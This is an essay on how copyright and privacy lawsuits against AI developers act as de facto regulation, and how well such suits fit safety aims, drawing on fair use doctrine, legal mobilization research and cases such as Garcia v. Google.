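# Copyright and Privacy Lawsuits as AI Governance, and What They Do for Safety

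## The lawsuits, the laws behind them and what counts as safety

Since 2023 authors, news publishers, musicians and public authorities have brought a growing number of cases against companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, many of them under copyright and privacy laws written for other purposes. In an early example, the Authors Guild, an American organisation for writers, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in September 2023. The novelists who joined the suit told the court that a program able to produce text very cheaply endangers writers' livelihoods. No American law forbids a company to build a program that competes with novelists, so they sued on narrower grounds. They allege, as Hendrix recounts in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026), that OpenAI fed their copyrighted books into its large language models, the programs trained on huge quantities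 of text that produce ChatGPT's answers.

The authors' grievance is that they are being replaced, but the legal claim they have to plead and prove is unauthorised copying. Copyright is their legal hook, an existing law that lets them bring a grievance to court although it was meant for something else. People who object to AI because it concentrates power in a few companies, or because they think it dangerous, also often find no law against what troubles them and use other existing laws instead.

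Copyright and privacy lawsuits can work like regulation. De facto governance means the rules that developers follow because of court cases or the threat of them, although no legislature or agency set those rules for AI. For example, a developer might start buying books it would once have downloaded because it saw a rival have to pay for downloading them. Such a rule may not make anyone safer, and judging whether it does requires some background in the law.

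### Copyright and fair use

Copyright gives the owner of rights in a book, article, song or picture the exclusive right to copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. Anyone else who does any of these things without permission infringes, unless an exception applies. Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words or notes, but not ideas, facts or styles. A model therefore does not infringe merely by writing in the style of a living novelist.

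Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright*, a law firm's survey of rulings up to mid-2026, separates three points at which an AI company might infringe copyright. The company may copy works to train a model, the finished model may contain copies, and the model's output may reproduce a work. Most suits focus on training. The dispute over the model itself is about memorization, which means storing training text or images closely enough that someone can reproduce them. Courts have already disagreed on this. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models had stored song lyrics, while the English High Court found that Stability AI's image generator did not store the pictures it had learned from.

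In the United States the main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Judges decide it case by case on four factors that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask above all whether it is "transformative", that is, whether it serves a different purpose from the original.
2. The nature of the work. A novel gets more protection than a technical manual.
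3. How much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

No formula combines the four factors. In the first rulings on generative AI, the second and third had little influence even though the developers had copied creative works whole, and Clifford Chance expects the fourth to matter most. Authors' fear of being replaced might also be considered under the fourth factor. Judge William Alsup, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, held that an explosion of competing works is "not the kind of competitive or creative displacement that concerns the Copyright Act". Judge Vince Chhabria, deciding *Kadrey v. Meta* the same month, thought that a flood of machine-made books could count as market harm, though the authors before him had brought no evidence of it. Lawyers call this theory market dilution. Cleary Gottlieb's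 *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) explains that the US Copyright Office had endorsed a version of it a month earlier, in guidance that does not bind the courts. Legal scholars have been very sceptical of the theory. Alsup's view would exclude the fear of replacement from copyright cases, while Chhabria's may make it the authors' strongest argument.

Other countries have no general fair use defence. A 2019 European Union directive lets companies copy works for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out. The law that applies usually depends on where the training physically takes place, and according to Clifford Chance, this is why so many of the suits are American.

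### How a suit puts pressure on a company

Proving how much money a novelist lost because a model was trained on their novel would be close to impossible. Under American law, an owner who registered the work in time can instead ask for statutory damages, a sum that the court chooses within a fixed range. The range is ordinarily $750 to $30,000 for each work, rising to a maximum of $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Because damages are set per work, a company's potential liability grows with the number of works in its training data. In the litigation against OpenAI, publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If every work qualified, the ordinary minimum would total $8.1 billion and the maximum for wilful infringement about $1.6 trillion. Some of the works may well not qualify, and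 no court is likely to award anything near the second figure, but a company's lawyers and investors still have to estimate what the risk could cost.

A class action makes the threat of a lawsuit credible even when the plaintiffs could never afford to sue individually. One or a few people can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position if a judge certifies the group as a class. After a judge certified such a class, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, over books copied from pirate websites.

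That agreement was a settlement, a contract that ends a suit without a final ruling. Most US civil cases that don't fail early end this way. A judge has to approve a class settlement, but even then it binds only the people in the case and sets no precedent. Other developers can learn from it how much similar conduct may cost them, but not whether that conduct is lawful.

A plaintiff first needs standing, the right to bring the case. In federal court, that means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. A copyright owner whose book a company has copied can usually show such an injury. Someone who fears that a future AI system will help a stranger build a weapon usually cannot, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm alone does not support a claim for damages. Standing is a large part of why worries about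 AI reach the courts as disputes over copying.

A suit that survives its first challenges moves into discovery, where each side must hand over relevant evidence, including internal messages. Most developers keep secret exactly what is in their training data, so discovery can give the opposing side records that outsiders would otherwise never see. The public may still not see them, because courts routinely issue protective orders, which limit who may read the evidence and what they may do with it.

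If the important facts are not in dispute, the judge can then decide the case without a trial, by summary judgment. A plaintiff who wins may get damages, and may also ask for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. An injunction changes what a company may do, even if the company is rich enough to pay damages and carry on. The Copyright Act also allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies. Whether that could include a trained model depends partly on the argument about memorization.

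### Data protection in Europe and privacy law in the United States

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects the people whom data describe. Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person, and an organisation may collect or use it only on one of six legal grounds, of which consent is the best known. Developers that train on text from the open web cannot ask everyone mentioned in it for consent, so they tend to rely on "legitimate interests", a ground that requires them to weigh their own interest against the rights of those people.

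An organisation must also tell people what it does with their data, collect no more than it needs, keep the data accurate and secure, and assess the risks in advance where its plans are likely to endanger people's rights. People can ask to see, correct or erase their data. Several of these duties are hard to meet with language models, because the models can generate false statements about real people and nobody can easily remove an individual item from them.

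Each member state has an independent data protection authority to enforce the regulation. The authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters normally leads cross-border cases, and a board of all the authorities settles disagreements among them. An authority can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can demand documents, order changes, forbid a use of data, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In 2023, Italy's authority used its power to restrict data use against ChatGPT. Individuals can also sue for compensation, but enforcement does not depend on them. A regulator does not need standing and can act before anyone has lost money.

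The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute, as Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D note in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). It has a patchwork of state laws and subject-specific federal laws, which differ in who may enforce them. The federal law on children's online privacy requires a parent's consent before a service collects data from a child under 13, and leaves enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and the states. A 2008 Illinois law requires consent to collect biometric identifiers such as face scans and voiceprints. It lets private individuals sue for fixed sums, which attracts class action lawyers for much the same reason that statutory damages in copyright do.

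A case against Suno, whose software generates songs, shows how freely plaintiffs can choose which laws to sue under. Jason Isbell and other musicians are suing the company in Boston under the Illinois biometric law and the right of publicity, which protects a person's control over the commercial use of their identity. They make no copyright claim, though their objection to Suno is presumably much the same as that of the record companies that sued it for copyright infringement. The Chicks and 15 others joined the musicians' suit on 24 November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*, a news feed relaying a trade press report.

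### The litigation in late 2026

The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 65 American suits in its *map of ai copyright lawsuits* in early December 2025 and 85 in late February 2026, with another 27 in other countries. By 31 August the American total had reached 139, including settled cases, according to the blog's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026). On 29 September a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court decided against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a search tool. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. On 4 November a California judge dismissed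 music publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive over the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs, but allowed the publishers to amend and refile them, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Plaintiffs filed eight more AI copyright suits that month, according to Harfield's (2026) *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, published by an association of copyright owners.

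The main pending decision is in New York, where a judicial panel sent a dozen suits against OpenAI, including the Authors Guild's, to Judge Sidney Stein in April 2025. Both sides have asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. They finished their written arguments in November, and the court has not yet set a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). Stein also accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Hendrix lists the screen actors' union and the economist Joseph Stiglitz on the plaintiffs' side, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the American Library Association on OpenAI's. Judging by the names, the outsiders disagree about copyright, pay and competition much more than about how dangerous AI is. Stein's ruling will not bind other judges, and an appeal seems almost certain.

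### What counts as safety

Safety-relevant governance means rules and practices that lower the chance of serious harm from AI systems. Six matters make it concrete enough to serve as a yardstick for the lawsuits:

- Testing before release. The developer looks for dangerous abilities and failures while it can still hold the system back.
- Incident reporting. When something goes wrong, the developer tells an authority that can warn others.
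- Outside scrutiny, by people who do not answer to the developer and who can examine its systems and records.
- Secure and careful development, which includes guarding models against theft and tampering and keeping track of what went into them.
- Pace, meaning how fast companies train and release more capable systems compared with how fast anyone learns to control them. Whether slower is always safer is itself in dispute.
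- The capacity of the state to act. Officials need expertise, staff and legal powers, and legislators need time and attention to provide them.

A single lawsuit can improve one aspect of safety and worsen another, which is a reason to score each aspect separately instead of asking whether the lawsuit was good for safety overall.

The harms in question range from injury to a single user to catastrophe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over alleged harms to individual users. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. More severe harms include large cyberattacks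 and help with biological weapons. At the extreme, some researchers fear that people could lose control of highly capable systems altogether.

People disagree about what counts as safety. Some count lost livelihoods, surveillance and bias as safety problems, and argue that a definition that excludes them puts speculative dangers ahead of people whom AI is hurting now. Others reserve the word for death and disaster, and worry that a broader definition would let a company claim progress on safety by settling a royalty dispute. Concentrated power is hard to classify because an extreme form of it could itself be a catastrophe.

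The narrower meaning of safety is more useful for judging lawsuits. If unlicensed copying counted as a safety harm, every court victory over copying would improve safety by definition, and there would be nothing to investigate. Lost income and lost privacy can be serious wrongs without being safety harms in this sense. They count when the response to them also changes one of the six matters on the list. People who accept the list may still score the same case differently. An order that keeps young children off a chatbot is a large gain for someone concerned with injuries to users, but nearly irrelevant for someone whose main fear is a system that nobody can switch off.

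## When the legal claim differs from the complaint

Whether a lawsuit improves testing, outside scrutiny or any other part of safety depends partly on how closely it follows the grievance behind it. In a suit that rests on a legal hook, such as the novelists' copyright case against OpenAI, the law forbids, or arguably forbids, the defendant's alleged conduct, but not for the reason the plaintiff sued. Smith's *Weaponizing Copyright* calls copyright a "legal gap filler" when people use it this way, and considers it better at protecting privacy than privacy law is.

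A suit whose legal claim differs from the complaint is easy to confuse with a test case, which a group brings or adopts to settle what the law means for many people. *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case against segregated American schools, was a test case whose legal claim matched the complaint, because the families objected to segregation and asked the court to forbid it. The Authors Guild's suit is arguably both kinds, since a ruling on its members' books would affect every other writer.

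Using a pretext means choosing one legal claim over another that fits the complaint better. Murder and bootlegging were both crimes in 1931, but federal prosecutors charged the Chicago gangster Al Capone with failing to pay income tax because they could prove it. People who use a legal hook often have no better-fitting law to choose, although the distinction is less clear when such a law exists but the plaintiff would probably lose under it.

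A claim that rests on a hook can be strong, unlike the claim in a nuisance suit, where the plaintiff has a weak case and hopes the defendant will pay to avoid the cost of fighting it. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle, far more than a defendant would pay just to avoid that cost.

Many ordinary plaintiffs have mixed motives. A record company may dislike machine-made music but also want royalties, and copyright covers lost royalties. A reasonable test is whether the plaintiff would have sued over the legally protected harm alone.

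### How a grievance changes shape

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the route from injury to dispute into three steps: naming, blaming and claiming. In its asbestos example, shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They named the injury when they began to think of their condition as a disease, blamed someone when they held their employer or the manufacturer responsible, and made a claim when they asked for a remedy. If the other side refuses, there is a dispute. Most injuries never become disputes, because people don't notice the harm, blame nobody for it, or complain only to their friends.

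A grievance can change at any of these steps, but lawyers and courts have the most influence over the last one. Felstiner and colleagues describe people hurt by a defective product, some of whom want the manufacturer to make it differently. Courts award only money for unintentional injuries, and the lawyer, whose fee comes out of that money, has little reason to hold out for anything else. A demand for safety that would have benefited everyone becomes payments to the people who sued.

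Publicity can also reverse this process. A Chicago woman who had won damages from the police over a strip search described her case on television, and hundreds of women called the station with similar stories. The broadcast made police practice a shared complaint again after her lawsuit had turned it into a private one. Hammerslev, in *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, draws on 572 articles that use or cite the three-step account and finds that the early stages are more complicated than a direct progression from injury to claim.

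The novelists easily named their injury and decided whom to blame, but at the third step, making a legal claim, their grievance changed from being replaced to being copied. People who worry about dangerous AI tend to get stuck at the first step, naming an injury, because the people a future system might hurt have not been injured yet and cannot know who they are. The legal opportunity structure, scholars' term for the laws, costs and judges that make some claims easier to bring than others, favours grievances about things that have already happened to somebody.

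### Three questions about fit

Fit is how closely the harm, the claim, the remedy and the resulting change in conduct correspond to one another. Three questions test it:

1. Does the claim name the harm? The wrong that the plaintiff has to prove should be the thing that hurts people, or at least something close to it.
2. Does the remedy reach the conduct? Winning should make the defendant stop or change whatever causes the harm. A payment may do so if it is large enough, but a company can also treat it as a cost of doing business.
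3. Does the changed conduct lower the risk? A company can obey a court order completely and leave everyone in as much danger as before.

A suit can fail the first question and pass the other two, so a legal claim that doesn't match the underlying complaint can still be useful. The third question matters most for safety.

Suppose one AI developer pays for every book, article and database it uses, and trains a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Another downloads 10,000 pirated novels and trains a model that only estimates how difficult a novel will be for a twelve-year-old. The first developer would not be liable for copyright infringement. The second could owe between $7.5 million and $1.5 billion in statutory damages if a court found the infringement wilful and every book qualified. It might also have to destroy its copies, and perhaps the model. That would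 be a fair result for the novelists, but it would not make the world safer. The first developer might not be liable under privacy law either, because a model can learn a good deal of virology without any personal data.

The example shows that danger and copyright infringement can each occur without the other, but it doesn't show how often they occur together. Companies that build the most capable models also tend to use the most text, so a large copyright bill might well fall on the developers that safety researchers worry about. But the same companies can best afford licences, and once they have bought them the law treats them like the first developer. We would need evidence from real companies to know whether the expense would slow them down in the meantime.

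### An actress with a copyright claim

In July 2011 Cindy Lee Garcia answered a casting call for an adventure film set in ancient Arabia. She earned $500 and spoke two sentences. The writer-director then had another voice dubbed over hers and used five seconds of her performance in *Innocence of Muslims*, a film attacking the Prophet Mohammed. After he put a trailer on YouTube, an Egyptian cleric called for the killing of everyone who helped make the film, and Garcia received death threats.

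Garcia first sued Google, which owns YouTube, in a California state court for invading her privacy and violating her right to control the use of her likeness. The judge refused to grant an emergency order. She dropped that suit on 25 September 2012 and filed another in federal court the next day (McKeown, 2015, *Garcia v. Google*). In the new suit, she accused Google of copyright infringement, arguing that she owned the copyright in her five-second performance.

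Her copyright claim succeeded temporarily. The trial judge turned her down, but in 2014 a divided three-judge appeals panel ordered Google to remove the film within 24 hours, and later amended the order to allow versions without her performance. A larger bench of the same court reversed the panel in May 2015 by ten votes to one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The 9th Circuit Rights the Balance* (2015), a law firm's account of the case, Google had by then spent nearly 15 months under the order.

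McKeown, writing for the majority, took the threats seriously. But copyright protects an author's interest in selling and controlling a work, and Garcia was asking for protection from people who wanted to kill her. McKeown called this a "mismatch" between the claim and the danger, and described the harms as "untethered from" copyright. She also said that privacy law might offer Garcia a better remedy and that other claims, such as defamation, remained open.

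Garcia's legal claim was not about the harm she feared, but the remedy did affect Google's conduct, since the film came off YouTube. It is doubtful that this made her any safer. The trial judge had noted that the trailer had already been online for five months, and concluded that she had not shown that removing it would prevent that harm.

When a judge stretches a poorly fitting law to help one sympathetic plaintiff, the ruling can harm other people. Here, the order kept the public from seeing a film at the centre of an international controversy. It would also have changed the law for everyone else it covers. If five seconds of acting carried its own copyright, so would the work of every extra. McKeown mentions the 20,000 who appeared in the *Lord of the Rings* films, each of whom could then have tried to block distribution.

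In a talk later that year, McKeown described a growing number of claims like Garcia's, which use copyright to remedy personal harms such as invasion of privacy. Goldman and Silbey (2020) argue in *Copyright's Memory Hole* that treating copyright as a general-purpose privacy law harms everyone, because it removes valuable works from the public knowledge that copyright exists to expand. They allow for exceptions, and a summary by Santa Clara Law, Goldman's law school, gives the example of a work that its author has never released. Copyright suits that situation much better, since it has long let authors decide whether to publish.

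### Al Capone's taxes

Capone's prosecution seems to be the best argument for using whatever law is available. The tax charge was not about the harm he did, but prison removed him from Chicago. This worked partly because a prisoner cannot easily carry on any of his crimes, whatever the charge. Copyright remedies are much narrower. A developer that pays damages and deletes its pirated books can go on training and releasing models.

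Richman and Stuntz (2005) argue in *Al Capone's Revenge* that the public has more to lose from such prosecutions than the defendant does. Lawyers had mostly discussed whether the prosecutions are fair to the defendant, and had mostly decided that they are. But when prosecutors convict a murderer of murder, voters learn that someone committed the crime, how it happened and whether the police did their job. When prosecutors convict him of tax evasion instead, voters learn little of this. Other criminals could also learn the wrong lesson from Capone's case, which is to avoid publicity and file a tax return.

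The problem came up again after the attacks of September 2001, when the US Justice Department charged people it suspected of terrorism with immigration offences and other lesser crimes. It then wanted credit for locking up terrorists, though it had never proved in court that they were terrorists. Even so, Richman and Stuntz don't want to ban the practice. They accept that prosecutors in terrorism cases may have no realistic alternative, and they think Capone's case was fair because everyone already knew what he had done.

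This argument about prosecutors applies only in part to lawsuits over AI. A prosecutor answers to the public and owes it an honest account of what the defendant did, but a novelist who sues a company has no such duty. The argument applies much more strongly to an attorney general or data protection authority that fears a product is dangerous but brings a case about consent forms. The concern about sending the wrong message applies no matter who sues. If a developer with careless safety practices loses a copyright case, its competitors learn to check the source of the books they train on. Legislators who follow the case hear a lot about pirate websites and may hear nothing about the developer's safety practices.

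### Should the plaintiff's motive matter?

Fromer (2015) argues in *Should the Law Care Why Intellectual Property Rights Have Been Asserted?* that judges should seriously consider a plaintiff's motive before granting a remedy. On her account, copyright gives authors a reason to create by protecting them from copies that would take their sales, so someone who sues for a reason other than protecting sales seeks the law's benefit without serving its purpose.

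Her clearest example is a case involving the reclusive billionaire Howard Hughes. A company formed to control what people published about him learned of a forthcoming biography, bought the copyright in some old magazine articles about him, and six days later sued the biographer for quoting them. The trial judge blocked the book, but the appeals court lifted the ban, and most of its judges objected to the company's purpose as well as its claim. Judges have not been consistent, however. When the novelist J. D. Salinger sued over a biography that drew on his unpublished letters, the trial judge wrote that Salinger's real injury was to his privacy, which copyright does not protect. The appeals court ruled for Salinger without discussing his motive.

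The standard reply is that an owner's reasons for enforcing a right do not affect its validity. According to Richman and Stuntz, the equivalent reply almost always succeeds in criminal cases, because tax evasion is a real crime and a gangster's worse crimes are no reason to excuse him from punishment for it. Motives are also hard to establish. Fromer concedes that when an author's heirs refuse permission to quote, they may be protecting a reputation or holding out for more money.

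A motive test would have odd results in AI cases. A novelist who had told a newspaper that AI frightened her would have a weaker case than a publisher that had kept quiet, even if the developer had copied their books in the same way. Defendants would demand their opponents' private messages to look for hostility to AI. Fromer's test might not exclude the novelists anyway, because they fear that AI-generated books will take their readers. That fear is much closer than a death threat to the market harm that copyright covers, though judges disagree about how close.

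The Garcia ruling suggests a more workable approach. McKeown asked whether copyright protects against the harm the order was meant to prevent, not whether Garcia had a proper motive. She also left room for a judge to consider wider consequences where the copyright claim is strong. Under this approach, valid claims can proceed whatever the plaintiff thinks of AI, and courts consider how well the legal claim fits the complaint when they choose a remedy, which is where the question has the most practical effect.

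### Which disputes about AI reach a written opinion

Solow-Niederman (2024) argues in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* that lawsuits over AI already amount to regulation, because judges are deciding who can seek redress and what counts as a harm. She thinks the loss of jobs to AI fits poorly within copyright law, and she notes that judges tend to dismiss privacy claims unless the injury is concrete. When programmers sued GitHub, which hosts computer code, the judge rejected their privacy claims because they had not identified the private information at stake.

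Yu and Hutson (2026) measured the pattern across the US federal courts in *Visible to the Court*. They searched a government archive for judges' written opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence within the first ten pages. The search, last run on 25 April 2026, found 727 opinions. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central, leaving 559 from 2006 to 2026.

The team developed its list of topics by reading five random batches of ten opinions and revising the list after each. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the rest. To check the results, two people coded 50 of the opinions by hand. Agreement on the topic was 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

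| Main topic of the opinion | Opinions | Share of all 559 | Share excluding AI used in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | – |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Anti-competitive conduct | 18 | 3.2% | 5.3% |

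The largest group consists mostly of cases in which somebody gave the court a document written with AI. These cases have little to do with governing developers. Without them, intellectual property makes up about two-fifths of the remaining opinions, but that category includes patents, trade secrets and trademarks as well as copyright. In 57 of the 135 intellectual property opinions, one owner of an AI system was suing another. Only 29, about 5% of all the opinions, involved people or companies suing an AI owner over the use of their work in training.

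Yu and Hutson started with a list of policy problems that the law professor Ryan Calo drew up in 2017. One was "safety and certification", and they found no lawsuits in that category. Courts have no power to set up a general system for certifying AI as safe, so this is not very surprising. They also found few cases about AI displacing workers. Some of that grievance appears in the novelists' suits, which a researcher who sorts cases by legal claim will file under intellectual property.

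The researchers then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and failures. Safety failures and limitations of AI systems accounted for 26% of the incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale made up another 8.5%. Neither group had a clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15% of incidents but under 5% of opinions, calculated from a smaller total of 469 opinions. Intellectual property made up a larger share of opinions than of incidents. The closest category in the database, the devaluation of human effort, contained two incidents, or 0.2%.

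Yu and Hutson conclude that federal rulings depend less on where AI does harm than on which harms existing laws recognise. The comparison supports this conclusion, but less strongly than it appears to from the percentages, because the database groups events by what went wrong and the opinions by what the plaintiff had to prove, and a single coder matched the two sets of categories. The "harmful conduct" group probably contains some safety failures. It includes a suit against a railway that allegedly relied on automated track monitoring instead of fences, and another over an attack on an Uber passenger whose ride the company's model had already flagged as a high risk for sexual assault.

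Their explanation for the gap is more persuasive than the figures. Many cases about what an AI system did to someone end before a judge considers the harm, because the plaintiff lacks standing, has agreed to private arbitration, or is blocked by Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Force v. Facebook*, an appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims over an algorithm that had recommended content linked to terrorist attacks, so it never decided whether the algorithm had done any harm. Plaintiffs therefore sue over earlier conduct, such as how a company collected its data or advertised its product, where the law is clearer and sometimes offers fixed damages.

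In 1980, Felstiner and colleagues warned, "Viewing cases as things creates a temptation to count them." Court opinions are a poor measure of the number of suits, because a suit that settles early may never produce one and a long case can produce several. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World had counted 85 American copyright suits against AI companies by late February 2026. Two months later, Yu and Hutson found only 44 opinions about generative AI on any subject, apart from those about its use in court. Their search missed opinions that refer only to an "algorithm", and it left out state courts, where some of the injury suits over chatbots began. No count of opinions can include people who never learned that an AI system had harmed them, or who learned of it and found no law to sue under.

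## What research on legal mobilization says lawsuits can do

Beyond any court ruling, a lawsuit may bring publicity, allies or a stronger position in negotiations, and it may move an issue up the political agenda. Scholars call these the indirect effects of litigation and study them as part of legal mobilization, the use of law by individuals, groups or movements to press their aims, in and out of court. Most of their evidence comes from American campaigns over race, sex and sexuality, and they disagree about how much those campaigns gained by suing.

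### Why groups go to court

Opponents of a bill in the US Congress can block it at any of many points. As Barnes explains in *The Politics of Litigation* (2019), polarised parties and narrow majorities have made new laws even harder to pass, so activists may see a lawsuit as their best chance. Congress also encourages lawsuits by often leaving the contested parts of a statute vague, which leaves judges to decide them, and by increasingly relying on private plaintiffs to enforce its laws. Private enforcement costs the federal budget very little and bypasses agencies that an industry might capture.

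Which groups sue, and over what, depends largely on the legal opportunity structure. The law has to recognise the wrong, the plaintiff needs standing, somebody has to pay the lawyers, and the judge has to be receptive. A weakness in any of these can keep a complaint out of court. Copyright owners are well placed to meet most of these conditions, and may recover their legal fees if they win. People who fear a future catastrophe tend to lack standing.

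A group's own resources matter too. In *Law, Litigation, and the Politics of Social Movements*, the political scientist Michael McCann lists money, lawyers, leaders and powerful allies among them. He also points out that opportunities change, since war, economic crisis or a rapid shift in population can weaken dominant groups enough that they make concessions they would once have refused.

On this account, if judges accept the fair use defence broadly, many plaintiffs will look for another law to sue under instead of giving up. The musicians suing Suno under an Illinois biometric statute may be an early example.

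### Rosenberg's doubts about courts

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argues in *Courting Disaster* (2005), as he did in his book *The Hollow Hope*, that courts rarely produce social change unless a political movement already supports it. Judges depend on other people to carry out their rulings, and those people may refuse.

Rosenberg's main example is *Brown v. Board of Education*. Ten years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, only about 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. He attributes the later increase to federal money for districts that desegregated and the threat of losing funds for those that did not. He finds little evidence that *Brown* inspired the civil rights movement, and thinks it may even have delayed progress by provoking segregationists before the movement was strong enough to answer them.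 The cases also used up money, and Martin Luther King complained that raising funds for legal action "imposes intolerable hardships on the already overburdened".

Abortion is a more complicated example. By the time the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, campaigners had persuaded eighteen states to relax their laws, and American doctors were performing nearly 600,000 legal abortions a year. Most hospitals refused to provide abortions even after the ruling. But the Court had also struck down a Georgia rule that allowed abortions only in accredited hospitals, so doctors and activists could open clinics wherever there was enough demand and not too much hostility.

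The example of the clinics suggests that a ruling works better when somebody has a reason to supply what it requires. Copyright rulings have this advantage, because publishers and record companies will gladly sell licences if a court holds that developers need them. It is harder to think of anyone, apart from a fairly small number of auditors and consultants, who would profit from making developers test their models properly.

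Rosenberg's third example, same-sex marriage, now looks less convincing than the first two. In 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the state could not deny marriage licences to same-sex couples. By the end of 2004 more than a third of the states had banned same-sex marriage in their constitutions. Rosenberg called the results disastrous and thought the campaign would have done better to lose its cases or never bring them. In 2015 the Supreme Court established the right nationwide. Public opinion had moved a long way by then, as his theory requires, so the ruling doesn't refute him, but it does show that a backlash can look very different after ten years than after one.

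When Rosenberg presented his argument, the law professor Jane Schacter objected that campaign groups use lawsuits as just one of several tactics. She also doubted that *Roe* created the anti-abortion movement, since people who felt strongly about abortion would have resisted legislation too. Rosenberg replied that he wanted to see how much these groups spent on anything other than litigation. Neither could show what would have happened without *Roe*, and every claim that lawsuits have helped or harmed AI safety has the same problem.

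Rosenberg allows that courts have sometimes helped a movement that was already strong. During the Montgomery bus boycott, a legal case gave the boycotters leverage. If he is right, lawsuits over AI will do little for safety unless people are also campaigning for it outside the courts.

### What a lawsuit can change without a victory

McCann agrees that courts acting alone have little power to force large changes quickly, but he objects to how Rosenberg measures success. Rosenberg asks whether people complied with a ruling and pays less attention to the plaintiffs' goals, which they could sometimes achieve without winning.

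McCann studied the campaign for pay equity, which sought to raise wages in jobs held mostly by women to the level of comparable jobs held mostly by men. He divides the campaign into four stages. In the first, lawsuits prompted workers to organise and begin describing low pay as a violation of their rights. In the second, campaigners used legal claims, among other tactics, to press for new pay policies. In the third, they struggled to turn those policies into raises. The fourth covers the campaign's influence on later movements.

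In Washington State, a public employees' union won a pay equity case in 1983 and lost it on appeal in 1985. Within months, the state agreed to raise pay in the affected jobs anyway. The appeals court's ruling had ended the immediate legal threat, but the union still had its members and the publicity from the case.

Leachman (2014) measured two indirect effects of litigation using data from more than two decades of the American LGBT movement. Litigation attracted more news coverage than other tactics, and organisations that litigated were more likely to survive. Groups that can afford lawyers may be more likely to survive anyway, so the second finding does not show that suing helped them. The publicity also had a drawback. According to McCann, Leachman found that reporters pay more attention to a movement's lawyers than to its grassroots activists, which gives the lawyers more influence over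 its aims.

Advocates can use even a narrow court victory as leverage when they lobby. In the 1980s, advocates for disabled children told state governments that federal judges were close to creating a general right to special education. The states feared having to pay for it themselves, so they joined parents in asking Congress to expand federal programmes. The programmes grew under President Reagan even though he opposed federal involvement in local schools. Barnes uses the case to show that litigation can help lobbying instead of replacing it. Something similar could happen with AI if developers came to prefer a federal statute to years of unpredictable lawsuits, although they might want a weak statute.

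NeJaime argues in *Winning Through Losing* (2011) that advocates can use even a defeat to raise money, recruit supporters and persuade legislators that no court will solve the problem for them. His evidence comes from *Bowers v. Hardwick*, the 1986 case in which the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy. At least 21 state advocacy organisations formed between that ruling and 2003, when the Court reversed itself. Eleven states decriminalised sodomy after *Bowers*, eight of them through their own courts. Depoorter similarly suggests in *Upside of Losing* (2013) that a defeat can draw attention to a bad law and prompt legislators to change it.

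The timing does not prove the defeat caused this growth, because AIDS was killing gay men in large numbers during the same years and would have driven many people to organise whatever the Court had said. NeJaime also recognises that a loss is useful only if the losers can pursue their goals elsewhere. After *Bowers*, gay rights advocates could still turn to state courts and legislatures. Opponents of same-sex marriage later closed off many of those alternatives by amending state constitutions.

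A more recent defeat, the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe*, supports him. Rosenberg had predicted in 2005 that such a decision might produce a massive mobilisation in favour of abortion rights, and supporters of those rights won most of the state ballot measures on the subject in the two years after the ruling. If OpenAI wins on fair use, authors could similarly use the defeat to demand a new copyright law, though it is less clear that anyone would use it to demand safety testing.

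### What litigation costs a movement

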